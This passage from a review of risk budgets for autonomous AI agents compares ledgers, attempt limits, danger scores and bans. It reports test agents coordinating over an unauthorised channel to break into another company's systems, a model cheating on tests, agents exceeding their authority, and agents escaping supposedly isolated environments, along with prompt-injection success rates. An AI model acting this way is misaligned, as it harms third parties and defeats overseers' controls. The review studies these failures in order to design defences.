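Mohammadi cautions that although the ledger keeps the declared charges within the budget, it keeps the actual losses within the budget only if those charges are accurate. The main simulation was designed so that the charges were accurate.

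### Adding probabilities and adding losses

A running budget of failure probabilities limits the chance of any failure, however the failures are related.

A sum of 95th percentiles has no such property, because value at risk is not subadditive. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th percentile loss is zero, so it uses none of a budget measured by that percentile. An agent that takes 100 such actions independently has a 63% chance of losing $100,000 at least once, and still uses none of its budget. The worst things an AI agent could do are probably more like this action than like a purchase that is hard to resell.

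Chen's charges are also percentiles of losses, but each charge's small probability of being too low counts against a shared allowance. The resulting limit holds however the losses depend on one another, provided that each charge's probability of being too low is no higher than stated.

Suppose the company with the purchasing agents wants the limit to hold with probability 95% over as many as 50 purchases. Each charge can then have at most a 0.1% chance of being too low, which raises it from 52% to 76% of the purchase's value. The $250,000 budget covers about $328,000 of purchases instead of $481,000. This reduction of about a third is moderate for a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the losses are related. But the guarantee would still fail when recovery collapsed to 25%, because the 76% is based on losses on ordinary days.

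For rare catastrophes, an operator could keep a second ledger that adds up their probabilities. An action that might lose money and has a tiny chance of causing something much worse would be entered in both. Mohammadi allows for charges with several parts but didn't test them. The operator would also need far more evidence for the second ledger, since a 1% limit over 1,000 actions requires about 300,000 trials without a failure for each kind of action.

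### Agents that fail together

Copies of the same model, given the same information, tend to make the same mistake. Mohammadi looked for this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. One benchmark plants a malicious instruction in material that agents read while working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same planted instruction took the same external action, and 48% did for the least effective instruction.

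The public learned in July 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message channel and about 700 took part in the intrusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. If each agent had decided independently, with a 1% chance of joining, we would expect about 12 intruders, and 700 would be practically impossible.

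A budget that adds up each agent's probability of failure still works when the agents are not independent. Even then, Bouke gives the sum as the upper limit on the chance that at least one agent fails.

But the probability that at least one agent fails is a poor measure of risk when the damage depends on how many fail. One agent that attacks a company's systems may be easy to stop, but seven hundred agents that share what they find can do things that none could do alone. Adding up the harm each could do separately would therefore underestimate the total. Correlated failures also weaken the common safeguard of having one agent check another, because both may accept the same malicious instruction.

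### How many attempts to allow

Limiting the number of attempts is cruder than assigning a risk to each action, but much easier to enforce. Bouke derives how large the limit can be. An attempt ends the run if the agent completes the task, stops safely by giving up or asking a person, is stopped by a monitor, or causes an effect outside its permitted scope, which Bouke calls an escape. Otherwise the agent tries again.

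Write e for the probability that an attempt ends in an escape and h for the probability that it ends the run in any way. If both stay constant, the probability of an escape within K attempts is

$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\Big[1-(1-h)^K\Big].$$

The ratio e/h is the share of runs that would end in an escape if the agent could go on for ever. If the user tolerates a probability ε that is at least as large as this share, no limit is necessary. Otherwise the largest acceptable number of attempts is

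$$K_{\max} = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(1-\varepsilon h/e)}{\ln(1-h)} \right\rfloor.$$

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of ending in an escape, and the user tolerates a 1% chance of escape over the whole run. If only an escape can end the run, the limit is 10 attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of ending the run in any way, including by escape, the limit is 13. If that chance is 10%, no limit is needed, because 99% of runs end in some other way first.

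An agent's willingness to stop therefore matters a lot, especially on tasks it can't complete. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one.

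Giving the agent a way to stop can help. Bouke cites an experiment in which the tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of these tasks, but only 9% when it could flag a task for a person instead. The option has to work, though. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon a task, but a configuration error blocked the command, and it tried to give up seven more times.

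The formula depends on the assumption that e and h stay constant, and Bouke says explicitly that it isn't a guarantee. If an agent becomes more inventive after each failure, e may rise, which would make the limit too loose. Both numbers are also largely unknown. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found none that reported everything needed to estimate the whole process. In 79 of them, the researchers counted runs that ran out of attempts as ordinary failures, so readers can't tell how many agents were still trying when the run ended.

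### Budgets that count danger scores

In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) use one budget for all the steps of an agent's task, but measure it in points rather than probability. Before each step, their system (TAS) generates several possible outputs and scores the danger of each, using fixed rules and a second language model. It then averages the highest scores, giving the most weight to the worst, a measure similar to CVaR. If the average fits within the remaining budget, the step goes ahead. Otherwise, TAS rejects the step and lets the agent try something else. After about three rejections, it ends the task with a safe reply.

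Pan and colleagues tested TAS against malicious instructions placed directly in the user's request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.5% | 48.35% |
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | 40.35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.8% | 48.4% |

When nobody attacked them, the agents remained about as useful as before. The results were much better on another benchmark, AgentDojo, where the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell from 47.5% to 3.9%.

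These are real improvements, but the budget doesn't limit the probability of failure. Pan and colleagues recommend a budget of about 20 points, and their method doesn't connect 20 points to a probability such as 1%. If each attack on Llama3-70B has a 43.5% chance of success, and the attacks are independent, an attacker with ten tries has a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once.

It is also unclear how much sharing the budget across steps contributes. When Pan and colleagues removed the budget, direct attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded 87.75% of the time, the same as with no defence. So something has to block the dangerous steps, but this comparison doesn't show whether one budget for the whole task works better than a separate limit on each step.

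### Ceilings on single actions

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the risk of each action, but doesn't add the estimates up. An action must first pass fixed rules about who asked for it, which tools and data it uses, and whether a person must approve it. Its estimated risk must then be below a ceiling that depends on the task's security level.

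The system has a budget, but it counts resources such as money, mainly to prevent an agent from spending everything without producing a usable result. Risk below the ceiling doesn't use up any budget. If that risk is a probability, the ceiling is therefore an individual chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure at each decision but not the total across the sequence.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's budget may not exceed the first one's. This rule sets a ceiling on each budget without limiting the running total. If a risk budget followed this rule alone, an agent with 1% left could give 1% to each of ten sub-agents, for a total of 10%. Mohammadi's design avoids this by also counting every sub-agent's charge against the company's ledger.

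### Guardrails that estimate the probability of harm

Before these runtimes appeared, researchers had proposed checking each action's estimated probability of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and others, considers a guardrail for cases where the correct theory of the world is unknown. The guardrail weighs theories by how well they fit the evidence and searches for a plausible one that predicts serious harm from the proposed action. It uses that theory to make a cautious estimate of the probability of harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

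*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, from the same year, set out a broader programme combining a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that proves that an AI system's behaviour is acceptable or bounds the probability that it isn't. In 2025, Bengio and co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. One use would be to estimate whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

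A guardrail of this type could supply the risk estimates for a risk budget. If it only applied a threshold to each action separately, it would have the same weakness as the ceiling of Tripathi and colleagues. The estimates would be easy to add up but hard to make both reliable and low enough to be useful. If a guardrail could never estimate an action's risk at less than 0.1%, ten actions would use up a 1% budget.

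Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, write down a joint chance constraint for an AI system in use. They divide its risk into three parts, which come from its data, its hardware and its models, and give each part a budget. With R for the risk of part j, B for its budget, T for the number of steps ahead and ℱ_t for what the monitor knows at step t, they want

$$\Pr\big[R^{(j)}_{t+k} \le B^{(j)} \ \text{for all } j \text{ and } k = 1,\dots,T \mid \mathcal{F}_t\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

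R in this formula is an expected harm, so a system can meet the constraint and still cause harm. The count of T steps also restarts at every moment, just as the controller renewed its 15% limit each time it replanned, so the formula doesn't cap the total expected harm over the system's lifetime. Banerjee and Raju present the constraint as a goal and say that meeting it requires accurate estimates and effective interventions.

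### What laboratories and regulators require

The best-known public rules for AI contain no numerical limit on the total risk from an agent's actions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the overall remaining risk acceptable, but doesn't set an acceptable level. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats risk as a combination of likelihood and consequences, and lets each organisation decide how much to tolerate. California's 2025 law on advanced AI models defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, but sets no maximum probability.

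The large AI developers' published safety frameworks mostly base their requirements on what a model can do. If tests suggest that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for instance, the developer has to add safeguards before releasing it. This kind of threshold applies to the model as a whole and doesn't set a budget that shrinks each time an agent takes a risk. A developer could still use a numerical risk budget without publishing it.

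Aviation regulators set risk budgets by dividing up an accident rate per million flight hours. Nobody has a comparable rate for AI agents. Bouke collected 22 incident reports from 2025 and 2026, but they don't include how many forbidden attempts came before the one that succeeded, or how many a barrier stopped. A United Nations panel has called for incident reporting similar to the systems used in aviation and medicine. If the reports also included the number of attempts, regulators would have data for estimating a rate.

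### The case for a price

For a company that risks only money, a penalty may be better than a budget. The company could charge each purchasing agent the expected loss, which is 25% of an order's value in the main simulation, and let the agent buy whenever the benefit exceeds that charge. All 50 agents might then buy during the price jump, and the total loss could be several times $250,000, but each purchase would be worth its risk on average.

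The shared budget can't guarantee this because orders use it up as they arrive. It might block an order that would save $100,000 because an earlier order that saved $100 used the last of the allowance. Whether that matters depends on why the company chose $250,000. If a larger loss would bankrupt the company, the cap is worth some lost business. If the company could absorb the $600,000 that it lost on average without a shared budget, it may be turning away profitable orders needlessly.

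The two methods also work together. The runtime could raise the price of risk as the budget runs down, so that the least valuable orders drop out first. In Mohammadi's rough version of this, the runtime gives low-value orders less priority when little of the budget is left.

A penalty is less suitable when it is unclear how large the penalty for a loss should be, or when the penalty is applied only during training. A trained agent may not respond to the penalty as intended. The simulated tutors, for example, behaved the same after a hundredfold increase. The software that runs an agent can block an action regardless of what the agent has learned.

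### The case for a ban

An agent should be banned from actions that are never part of its job, however large its risk budget. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a database should have no permission to delete tables. A ban also doesn't require anyone to estimate a small probability, and that estimate is the weakest part of every budget described here.

Strong evidence supports clear limits in some settings. In one study that Bouke cites, agents exceeded their authority in 62% of runs across ten high-risk areas when their limits had become unclear. Restoring the original limits reduced this to zero, even though the agents still had the tools to break them. In another study, agents with tools broke the rules in up to 85% of runs, while agents that could only write text never did.

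Telling an agent what is forbidden isn't always enough, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew it was out of bounds. In 19 of the 22 incidents Bouke collected, agents could reach the open internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. A working barrier might have prevented many of these incidents without calculating risk. A risk budget would have needed the same barrier, because a runtime can't deduct from the budget for actions that bypass the runtime. Chen therefore makes no claim about agents that obtain passwords or bypass the interface.

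But bans can't cover the work agents are there to do. A purchasing agent has to buy things, and none of the 50 orders in the price jump justified a ban on its own. Tripathi and colleagues therefore apply fixed rules first and use risk estimates only for the actions that pass, so a low estimate can never override a rule.

Their tests also suggest that bans sometimes fail. The system intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a rule. If each forbidden action has an independent 5.2% chance of getting through, an agent that attempts 20 of them has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator who relies on bans therefore still has to account for the total probability of failure across the sequence.
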